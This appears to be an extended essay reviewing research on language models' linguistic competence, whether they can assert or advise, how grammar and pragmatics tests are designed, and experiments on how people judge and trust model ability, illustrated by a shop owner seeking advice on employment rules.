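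In their 2024 revision, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, thought even the claim about formal competence too generous. The ChatGPT of the time caught some agreement errors and missed others. It once justified a faulty sentence by stating that "was" agreed with the subject "sounds", an explanation they thought no human speaker would give. They also objected to the distinction itself, because brain damage can separate two abilities that normally develop together. Van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, however, consider the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain.

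In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division inside five models. They chose five formal and five functional tasks and found the "circuit" for each, a small part of the network that can perform the task even when the rest is disrupted. If models had a single language area, the circuits for formal tasks should have shared many components. They shared few, and also overlapped little with the functional circuits. But when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, the formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones. The separation is therefore partial, and neither kind of competence can be used to judge the other. Hanna and colleagues also noted that intensive post-training had markedly improved reasoning, so the 2024 verdict on functional competence was already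 becoming outdated. Only testing can establish how well current models handle grammar, hints and irony.

### Asserting, promising and advising

Even a model that understood an ordinance perfectly might not be able to advise anyone about it. Philosophers call asserting, promising and advising speech acts, because a person does something by saying the words. An adviser who tells a shop owner that the notice period is ten days vouches for that figure, and the owner can hold the adviser responsible if it is wrong.

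Reto Gubelmann, in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), argues that language models cannot perform speech acts. He reasons that using language is nearly always a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions, while a model is a mechanism whose purposes come from outside. In another paper, which Gvoždiak (2025) summarises in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gubelmann argues that a community's norms of use give words their meaning, and that these norms leave traces in the training data which a model can in principle learn. The two positions are compatible, because a sentence from a model could have meaning without being an assertion, as a sentence in a phrase book does.

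Gubelmann's requirement that a speaker be an organism is the most doubtful step, since it excludes models regardless of what they do. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably plan implicitly as they generate text, which would give them something like intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen are less sure, but warn against asking more of a model than of a small child, who refers to things successfully without being able to explain how.

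In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion, neither of which requires the speaker to be alive. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think models that developers have trained to be correct may meet the first condition but fail the second. They therefore allow that machines could make assertions, but do not hold that chatbots already do. They also discuss assertion by proxy, in which a person uses a system to assert something on their own behalf.

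Proxy assertion fits the Air Canada case, in which the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who are sceptics, come close to the same idea when they suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. It may not matter to the shop owner whether the model itself asserts anything, as long as the city office does so through the model.

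Promises are harder to handle in this way, because somebody has to keep them. If a chatbot's reply includes a promise to keep the shop owner's affairs confidential, whether they stay confidential depends on the company that stores the conversation, which may have made no such promise. Advice has to fit the person who receives it. A chatbot can prompt her for the number of people she employs, but if it doesn't, somebody still has to be responsible for the omission.

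### Judges and lawyers

Roles differ in which of these acts they involve and in who can object when one goes wrong. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) compares judges and lawyers in common law countries such as England and the United States, where a judge's decision becomes a rule for later cases.

| | Judge | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | To the public, to decide correctly and fairly | To the client, within the law and professional rules |
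| Test of good work | The decision is just, and the public can understand and challenge it | The argument persuades judges and other lawyers |
| Power over the law | Makes rules for later cases | Makes arguments that judges may accept or reject |
| Answerable to | The public and the state | Clients, who can sue for malpractice or go elsewhere |

Valvoda and colleagues conclude that automating lawyers raises fewer problems than automating judges. Some of the problems are technical and affect both roles. For example, a judge has to assess whether a witness is honest and a lawyer has to cross-examine the witness, and neither can do this from a transcript alone. In 2023 they wrote that models fell far short of what a judge needs, but better models may overcome technical problems like these.

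Other problems would remain even if the model were perfect. England has more than 3,000 judicial posts, filled by judges who can check one another, and a single system deciding every case would concentrate their power. Its mistakes could spread quickly, since each would become a rule for the next case. Human judges also live under the law they make, so they feel the effects of a bad rule, while a machine does not. In these respects, an official who makes decisions about citizens is more like a judge than a lawyer, and so is Diella, the AI system that Albania named a minister in 2025.

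The comparison also shows that a task can resemble a role, such as judging, without being the same as it. Researchers have trained models to predict the outcome of a case from its facts, but they take those facts from the written judgment. Judges set out the facts after they have decided the case, so their selection contains clues to the result. In court, a judge starts with two conflicting versions of the facts and has to work out which to believe.

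Valvoda and colleagues' test for lawyers is too narrow for some legal work. An argument based on an invented precedent may persuade until somebody looks it up, and much legal advice never reaches a judge. The shop owner's adviser owes her a duty, as a lawyer does, but no court will examine the advice before she changes the shift. However, Valvoda and colleagues point out that automated advice could reach people who cannot afford a lawyer, and they compare refusing to use the technology at all with withholding a new medical treatment.

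### Do roles need human-like understanding, and do models lack it?

Sceptics who conclude that language models cannot fill social roles usually rely on two claims: that the roles require human-like understanding, and that models lack it.

The claim about roles is too general. A lawyer's research has to be correct and relevant, and if a model can make it so, functional understanding is enough. Weizenbaum's therapist, who has to share in a patient's experience, and a judge assessing whether a defendant feels remorse are better examples for the sceptic. But much of what Valvoda and colleagues ask of a judge is standing rather than understanding. The judge must be subject to the same law as everyone else and answerable to the public. A system that understood people perfectly would still lack that standing, so one can argue against machine judges without showing that models understand nothing.

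Experts disagreed about whether language models understand language even before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The book also cites the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks researchers should settle the question by studying models' internal representations rather than by thought experiments alone.

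AI proofs of open mathematical problems are stronger evidence than a survey. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Checking programs verified every line of the proof, so its correctness does not depend on readers guessing what the author meant. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because no proof existed. Since Alpöge worked on it too, the result does not measure what Claude could have done alone. But it is now very hard to maintain that such models only rearrange familiar phrases and have no functional understanding of mathematics.

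Mathematics is also the subject in which the octopus would be least handicapped. Prime numbers can't be seen, and conceptual role theory works better for them than for physical objects such as coconuts. Developers can use a proof checker in training, which gives a model more than form to learn from. Bender and Koller similarly argued that a model could not learn what Java programs do from the code alone, but accepted that it might if it could interpret unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. The proofs are therefore compatible with their claim about learning from text alone, though not with the broader claim that today's models understand nothing. The proofs do not show that a model has experiences, or that it can tell a frightened client from an evasive one.

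If a proof-checking program accepts a proof, the proof holds no matter who produced it, and a failed attempt leaves no client with a fine to pay. Nobody therefore has to answer for a proof the way an adviser answers for advice. The shop owner has no program that can check advice about her employees before she acts on it, so she has to take somebody's word for it. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but she would still have nobody to complain to about them.

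## Tests of language ability

Researchers can measure how well a model handles language, whether or not it can assert or promise anything, but the results depend heavily on the method. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups tested the same OpenAI models on largely the same kinds of sentence. One concluded that the models could barely tell grammatical English from ungrammatical, while the other found them almost perfect on most points of grammar.

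### Asking for a verdict and comparing probabilities

Linguists call "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad" a minimal pair because they differ only in the feature being tested. One way to test a model on the pair is to ask about each sentence separately, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The model passes if it answers yes to the first and no to the second.

The other method does not ask the model anything. A researcher feeds it a sentence and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the successive words:

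P(Mary is sad) = P(Mary) × P(is, after "Mary") × P(sad, after "Mary is")

The researcher then does the same for "Mary are sad" and compares the two. Suppose the model gives "is" a 2% probability after "Mary" and "are" a 0.01% probability, and "sad" is equally likely after either. The grammatical sentence is then 200 times as probable, so the model passes.

Asking a language model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the model also has to know what "grammatical" means and put its sensitivity to grammar into words. A four-year-old who would never say "Mary are sad" might also be puzzled by the question.

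### The dispute over grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, to two versions of GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, and asked ten times whether each was grammatical. The models got 57% of the 2,400 answers right, where guessing would have given 50%. They answered yes three times out of four, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to a sentence contradicted the rest. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences more consistently, were far better at spotting the ungrammatical ones, and improved with repetition.

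In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) compared probabilities instead. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. The two GPT-3 models nearly always gave the grammatical version the higher probability, except on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people scored only 47%. The higher a sentence's probability relative to its partner's, the more likely people were to accept it. The answer key marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted them.

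Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had answered freely and the researchers had interpreted the replies. When Hu's team gave models the same instructions as people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but the oldest. The two GPT-3 models still scored near chance, so the wording of the question did not fully explain their low scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants.

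In *Reply to Hu et al*, the original team, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), objected that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one, since a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. They also found that Hu's team had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in "C", the letter for "correct". Scoring mistakes have also lowered models' scores. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined the open-ended answers from an earlier, unfavourable study and concluded that its coders had marked 25% of them ungenerously or wrongly.

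The failed cut-off shows that probability is a poor way to judge the grammar of single sentences, and leaves open what the models had learned. A sentence's probability depends on its length and content as well as its grammar. One of the grammatical test sentences, about a manuscript with a missing page, has 26 words. Each extra word multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one, so this sentence will almost certainly be less probable than the ungrammatical "Mary are sad". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) develops the point formally, and predicts that probability will work well within minimal pairs but may separate unpaired sentences poorly.

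Other evidence suggests that models' internal states reflect whether a single sentence is grammatical. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. The probe identified grammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did, whether or not the sentences were compared in pairs, and a probe trained on English also worked on other languages. But a model can contain information that it does not use when answering questions. Dentella and colleagues had good reason to distrust the answers of the models they tested, and Hu and colleagues had good reason to think that those answers understated what the models had learned.

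### Grammar tests on newer models

Asking models questions has become a better way to test them as they have improved. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 open models on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. All 17 models beat chance when Pasternak compared probabilities. When he asked which of two sentences suited the context, the small models did badly, but the largest Gemma 4 model scored 95.3%, far higher than it did when he compared probabilities.

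Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison becomes noisy. To check, he replaced capitals and bold type with strings of random symbols, which a model is even less likely to produce. As he had predicted, accuracy generally fell further when measured by probability than when measured by the model's choices. He suggests that probabilities measure something like producing language and that questions measure something like comprehending it, in which case neither is the single correct measure of a model's grammar.

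Leading models of early 2026 caught nearly all ordinary English mistakes, even when asked directly. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), which considers whether models can replace language teachers, found that GPT-5 caught all 39 errors in a set of 15 sentences, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each caught 38. But a low token limit could easily have made GPT-5 seem incompetent. When limited to 1,500 tokens per answer, it returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences because it had used all its tokens on intermediate reasoning. With a limit of 4,096, it completed 19.

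Models did much worse on *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS. It tested 53 models on 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, and half of the sentences contained an error. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it judged roughly two sentences in three correctly. Most models scored near chance, and they accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected sound ones. Several models, for example, accepted "Thaimaaseen" as the Finnish for "to Thailand", where the correct form is "Thaimaahan".

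The gap comes mainly from how the test's sentences were selected. Professional linguists wrote them with software that immediately showed which of five models got each sentence wrong. Only sentences that at least two models got wrong qualified, and the team then kept the hardest. It left the strongest models off this panel, and found that selecting sentences with the panel had barely affected the scores of Google's and OpenAI's models. The sentences are therefore hard for models in general. But they are a sample of the hardest cases, and the linguists were looking partly for mistakes that native speakers make. A model could score 0.36 on these sentences and still catch nearly every error in an ordinary English letter.

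In M-GATE's translation test, models did better on languages that make up a larger share of the text on the web, with a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of that share. The gap between rare and common languages has been shrinking with successive models, but a city office that uses a model to advise shop owners in Tigrinya still has more reason to check the output than one that advises them in Spanish.

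### Hints, assumptions and "this one"

An adviser also needs to understand pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on context, as in hints, irony and requests phrased as questions. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks "Do you sell paste?" and is told "I sell rubber cement". The customer understands that the shop has no paste, although the shopkeeper has not said so. Researchers commonly test this ability by having a model pick the intended meaning from a list. Some earlier studies found models comparable to people on such tests of irony, metaphor and indirect speech. However, the list makes the task easier because it shows the model that the remark needs interpreting.

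Models did less well with words whose meaning depends on who is speaking and where. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested people and seven models on scenes of two characters at a table with four objects. The task was to choose what one character would say about an object, from four options such as "I prefer mine" or "You prefer yours".

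| Words tested | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "mine" and "yours" | 93% | 85.7% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| "this one" and "that one" | 83% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |

Most of the models named the objects about as well as people did, so they could generally recognise what was on the table. Telling the models to work through the scene step by step nearly closed the gap for "mine" and "yours" but left a large one for "this one" and "that one". The comparison is not exact, because people saw where the characters were looking, while the models got a green square around the object and a written description. People themselves scored 83%, so a wrong answer on such a test does not prove that someone lacks the language. The best-known model in the study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and far stronger models have since appeared.

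Some questions rest on a false assumption. A competent speaker who is asked "How old is the current king of France?" replies that France has no king. If the shop owner asks how much notice the law requires for weekend shifts, and the law has no separate rule for weekends, a good adviser would correct her before answering. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well models write such replies with how well they judge existing ones. On one set of German questions with false assumptions, the small model Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own replies, but classified more than 30% of replies correctly. GPT-4o was about equally good at replying and judging on that set, and better at judging on a harder one. The false-assumption test covered only three models, all now old.

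Sieker and Zarrieß ran two other tests on 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One tested choices such as "the sun" over "a sun", which wrongly suggests that there are several. Many models judged sentences better than they wrote them, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time when writing and scored 14 and 18 percentage points lower when judging finished sentences. The study includes no human scores, though earlier work with the same German stories found that people reliably prefer the right word. In the other test, on logical conclusions, GPT-5 scored at or near the maximum in both writing and judging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge, but only because the scoring software could read just 5% of its answers.

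These results matter to an organisation that has one model write advice and another check it, because skill at one task is poor evidence of skill at the other. They are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after the study. Mowshowitz's complaint about Astra may reflect a remaining weakness in pragmatics, but confirming that would require running the tests again.

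### Underclaiming

Failures like these can still be cited after the models that produced them have been replaced. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, named the practice of understating what models can do "underclaiming" and traced it to four habits in research papers.

Researchers sometimes cite old failures as current ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that small additions to the passages in a reading test fooled existing systems, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 XLNet scored 69 on the same altered passages. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

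Studies of weaknesses also lag behind the models. Bowman took a random sample of ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. Anyone who surveys these studies is therefore comparing the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. The difference between old and new systems can be large. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

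The third habit is treating an argument about meaning as a claim about performance. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument if "meaning" is defined as a relation to things outside language. But by that definition, a translation program could have a rich internal model of the world and use it to translate superbly, yet have no access to meaning. The argument therefore does not imply that a model will do badly at translation or any other task carried out in words, although several papers cited it as if it did.

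Finally, researchers quote scores from tests built to defeat models. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Someone could build such a test for a careful person too, because careful human judges disagree about many language questions. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability. He criticises Bender, Gebru and colleagues for using such results to argue that models did not understand language at all.

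Bowman thinks underclaiming misleads policy in two ways. First, a company that can see a system working will stop believing critics who stress its limits in the hope of discouraging harmful uses, and may then ignore their accurate warnings, such as that the system treats some groups unfairly. Second, governments that think the technology is weak have little reason to prepare for its effects on work, surveillance or safety. This is an argument about incentives, since Bowman documents how researchers cite one another but does not measure how much officials believed them. He does not excuse hype either, and cites a 2018 paper that greatly overstated how close machine translation had come to human quality.

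His remedy is that anyone who reports a model's failure should state:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current ones;
3. whether the test was set up to trick that model or one like it.

He asks this only of failures, because developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to remove failures.

Dentella and colleagues object that if defenders can dismiss every failed test as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language can never be refuted. The same could happen if defenders answered every failure by pointing to a newer model. But readers can use Bowman's questions to identify which model a result applies to without dismissing the result, and a newer model may show the same weakness when someone tests it. Hu and colleagues, who called the original grammar test unfair, also reran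 it with different instructions and found that two models still failed.

### Bowman's questions applied

| Study | Models that fell short | Weaker than the best of late 2026? | Built to trick models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentella and colleagues | GPT-3 versions and ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Yes, by several generations | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-4o | Yes, by a wide margin | No |
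| Sieker and Zarrieß | Mostly small open models | Yes | No |
| Pasternak | Small open models, when asked directly | Yes | No |
| Burkert and colleagues | 53 models, including leading ones of 2026 | Some only slightly | Yes |

Dentella and colleagues state the limits of their result fairly well. Their title gives the number of models, their methods section gives the versions and dates, and they limit their main conclusion to the models' "current stage of development". The 57% becomes misleading when someone cites it in 2026 as a fact about language models. Their group's follow-up, *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), has to be read more carefully on the third question, because it kept four points of grammar on which earlier models had done badly. Selecting topics this way is much milder than selecting individual sentences that fool a model, but it still makes the test harder than a random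 sample of English would be.

Leivada and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on language and language models, relied partly on single exchanges with ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT objected to a sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it mistook the socks for food. The example shows that a model from early 2023 could misread a simple phrase. But it was weak evidence even then, and is weaker now, for the paper's broader conclusion that large language models put words together without understanding what the words mean.

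Burkert and colleagues report the most recent failures, but their test items are the most heavily selected. They disclose the selection in their abstract. However, they open by saying that models miss Finnish errors a child would catch, which is easier to quote than the account of how the linguists chose the items. An official who read only the opening might reject a model that would have served most residents well.

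### From a language skill to a role

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does in a particular test. A linguist studying what a model has learned about English is interested in competence, and has good reason to look at probabilities or internal states. A shop owner who asks a city's chatbot a question sees only its performance. Knowledge that the model never uses in its replies doesn't help her, and a blank reply leaves her without advice even if a higher token limit would have prevented it. A city office should therefore test the finished chatbot with questions worded as shop owners word them, including some that rest on a false assumption.

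If the chatbot did well, the office would know that it could handle questions of that kind under those conditions, but not whether the notice period in the reply was correct. No language test could show that anyone had taken on an adviser's duties. A bad result counts against a model only in roles that need the skill. Failing on M-GATE's sentences would matter to a publisher looking for a Finnish proofreader, but not to the shop owner, who loses nothing if her adviser accepts "Thaimaaseen".

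## Experiments on how people judge ability

Most shop owners will ask a chatbot a question or two and decide from the answers what else to use it for, without testing it systematically. Economists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people make that decision.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people predict, from a model's success or failure on one question, whether it will get another right. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do school arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

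To measure the function, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The team collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

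In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually left their estimates unchanged. The researchers then trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and chose most of the later pairs from those it ranked as most likely to. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT could eventually tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test pairs came from the top and bottom of its ranking, so people are probably less predictable on ordinary pairs. Their judgements still follow a pattern. For instance, BERT predicted a change of belief more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

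### How a better model can do worse

A model that can correctly answer every question its rival can, and more, may still do worse in everyday use, because people choose which questions to give it. This cannot happen on a benchmark, where every model gets the same questions.

In an invented example, a shop owner has 30 questions: ten about opening hours, ten about the minimum wage and ten about notice periods. The weaker of two models can answer only the questions about opening hours correctly. The stronger one can also answer all the wage questions and two of the notice questions. She tries both on a wage question. The weaker model fails, so she uses it only for opening hours. The stronger one succeeds, so she decides that it knows employment law and gives it all 30 questions. Each right answer saves her $20.

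| Invented example | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she gives it | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers | 10 | 22 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 8 |
| Net gain if a mistake costs $20 | $200 | $280 |
| Net gain if a mistake costs $200 | $200 | –$1,160 |

Once a mistake costs more than $30, she is better off with the weaker model. The stronger model would have saved her $400 if she had not used it for notice periods. She wrongly trusted it on notice periods because of how well it handled wages, which would have been reasonable with a human adviser.

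Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They did not watch people hand over questions. Instead they combined BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the models' actual answers, and scored each question as

y × b + α × (1 – y) × (1 – b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on a wrong answer relative to a right one. Someone with this α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). If a right answer saves the shop owner $20 and a mistake costs $200, α is 10 and she should want to be 91% sure.

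When the required certainty was 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a small and much less capable model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes are serious. Some of the failures would surprise most people. Llama-2, for example, worked out a quantity in economics and then got a line of arithmetic wrong, although people who had seen the first answer became more confident that it would get the second question right.

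The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. It rests on a gap of 1.3 percentage points across 500 sampled pairs, and GPT-4 still led when the required certainty was 90%. The researchers also divide the score by the total weight of the questions. When the required certainty is 99%, nearly all of that weight falls on the questions a model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions, and GPT-4 gets almost no credit for being wrong less often. The scores imply that people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 where it was wrong, and about 61% confident in Alpaca where it was wrong. It is safer to conclude that people foresaw a strong model's mistakes no better than a weak one's. Whether they would be worse off using the stronger model depends on how many mistakes it makes and how serious each one is.

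Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with models from 2026. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that gives a less worrying picture of how people react to uneven ability. In it, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more.

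Bids fell only slightly with more failures, from 27 cents after one to 21 cents after five. Under the rules, someone who expected nine successes in ten and cared only about average winnings should have bid 45 cents, and someone who expected five in ten should have bid 25. The people who saw the more reliable tool therefore bid furthest below what its record justified. They had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, but the bids are at least consistent with underrating a tool that works.

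### Projecting human preferences onto a model

Many decisions people might hand to an AI have no correct answer, because they depend on what the person wants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people know how a model would decide for them. "Alignment" here means how closely the model's choices match people's preferences. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine economic choices for themselves. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10%. They saw the chatbot's instructions but did not know it was GPT-4o.

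| Decision (averages) | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal pays each player more | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen when the aim is to guess two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

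In all nine problems, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale where 0 means the prediction matched the human average and 1 means it matched GPT-4o's, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. He and colleagues call this tendency anthropomorphic projection. In the gamble, people expected the chatbot to take slightly more risk than they did, but it took far less.

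Participants also projected their own tastes onto the chatbot. For every extra token that someone gave away out of 100, they predicted that the chatbot, which knew nothing about them, would give away about a third of a token more. Generous people also expected a generous chatbot on a gift problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating remembered answers. Their gambling choices were a much poorer guide to these predictions. People who used AI at least two days a week projected about as much as everyone else.

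Relying on one's own choice to predict a chatbot's is not obviously irrational, because it is some evidence of what people in general would do, and a chatbot trained on human text might do the same. When He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices, the participants relied on their own choices to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Relying on one's own choice causes larger errors when a model's choices are far from the human average, which is not true of every model. The researchers also queried three other models, and on a few problems people's predictions were closer to the model's choice than to their own. Newer models could reduce the average error further, but people with different tastes would still disagree about what the same chatbot will do.

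#### Why better alignment can hurt

He and colleagues prove that someone who underestimates a model's errors can end up worse off when the model improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman is deciding how much to give to a charity. Her usual donation is off by $10 from the amount she would choose if she knew all the facts, which aren't worth her time to find out. A chatbot's choice would be off by $21, but she expects only half that error, $10.50, so she makes her usual donation. Developers then improve the chatbot so that its choice is off by $19. She expects an error of $9.50, so she lets the chatbot decide, and her donation is off by $19 instead of $10.

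An improvement that brought the chatbot's error below $10 would have helped her. An improved model is dangerous when it still does worse than the person would have done alone, and the danger grows as people foresee less of its error. If she expected only a fifth of the error, she would let the chatbot decide even if it missed by almost $50. This result describes a simplified decision-maker, and nobody in the experiment actually delegated a choice.

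### Machines, tools and companions

People also form beliefs about models from what others tell them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. All three videos began with the same introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. One then explained how a model generates text, another described what tasks it suits, and the third presented it as a possible companion with intentions of its own. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

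The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.0, against 4.5 in the other groups. It also raised the average for capacities the researchers labelled emotional, which included having intentions, to 2.2, against 1.6. It did not change ratings for bodily capacities. The machine and tool videos had no such effect on beliefs about the model's mind, but they made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

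People who credited models with more of a mind did not trust their answers more. Trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.8, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.3. This counts against a simple version of the idea that people infer a model's competence from how much they think it understands.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues found the same effect on beliefs in 604 new participants. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They followed it 85% of the time when the response was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. The machine video lowered the second figure to 57%. Whether Theta was right made no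 reliable difference, but the researchers had picked questions that few people would know the answer to.

What people are told about a model's ability can also still affect their judgment after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each do three tasks with one of six models, the strongest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first read a description of the model they would use, or of a stronger or weaker one. Before starting, those who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, against 4.8 for those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, not on which description they had read.

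Morabito and colleagues also report that people's opinions of the model changed with whether it met their expectations, not with the quality of its work. This finding is less secure, partly because saying that a model beat your expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it rose. The study also used GPT-5 to grade the work, and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human raters, so the study could have missed a real link with quality.

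### Wording, length and confidence

Someone using a language model sees the text of an answer but not the probability the model assigned to it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much this limits people's ability to judge whether an answer is right, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants each read a model's responses to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

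The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Estimates by people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer about 59% or 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the usable information in the token probabilities about how reliable the answers were.

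A second experiment varied the explanations' opening words ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and their length, from a bare answer to a long paragraph. Readers' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations made readers no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small study of 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

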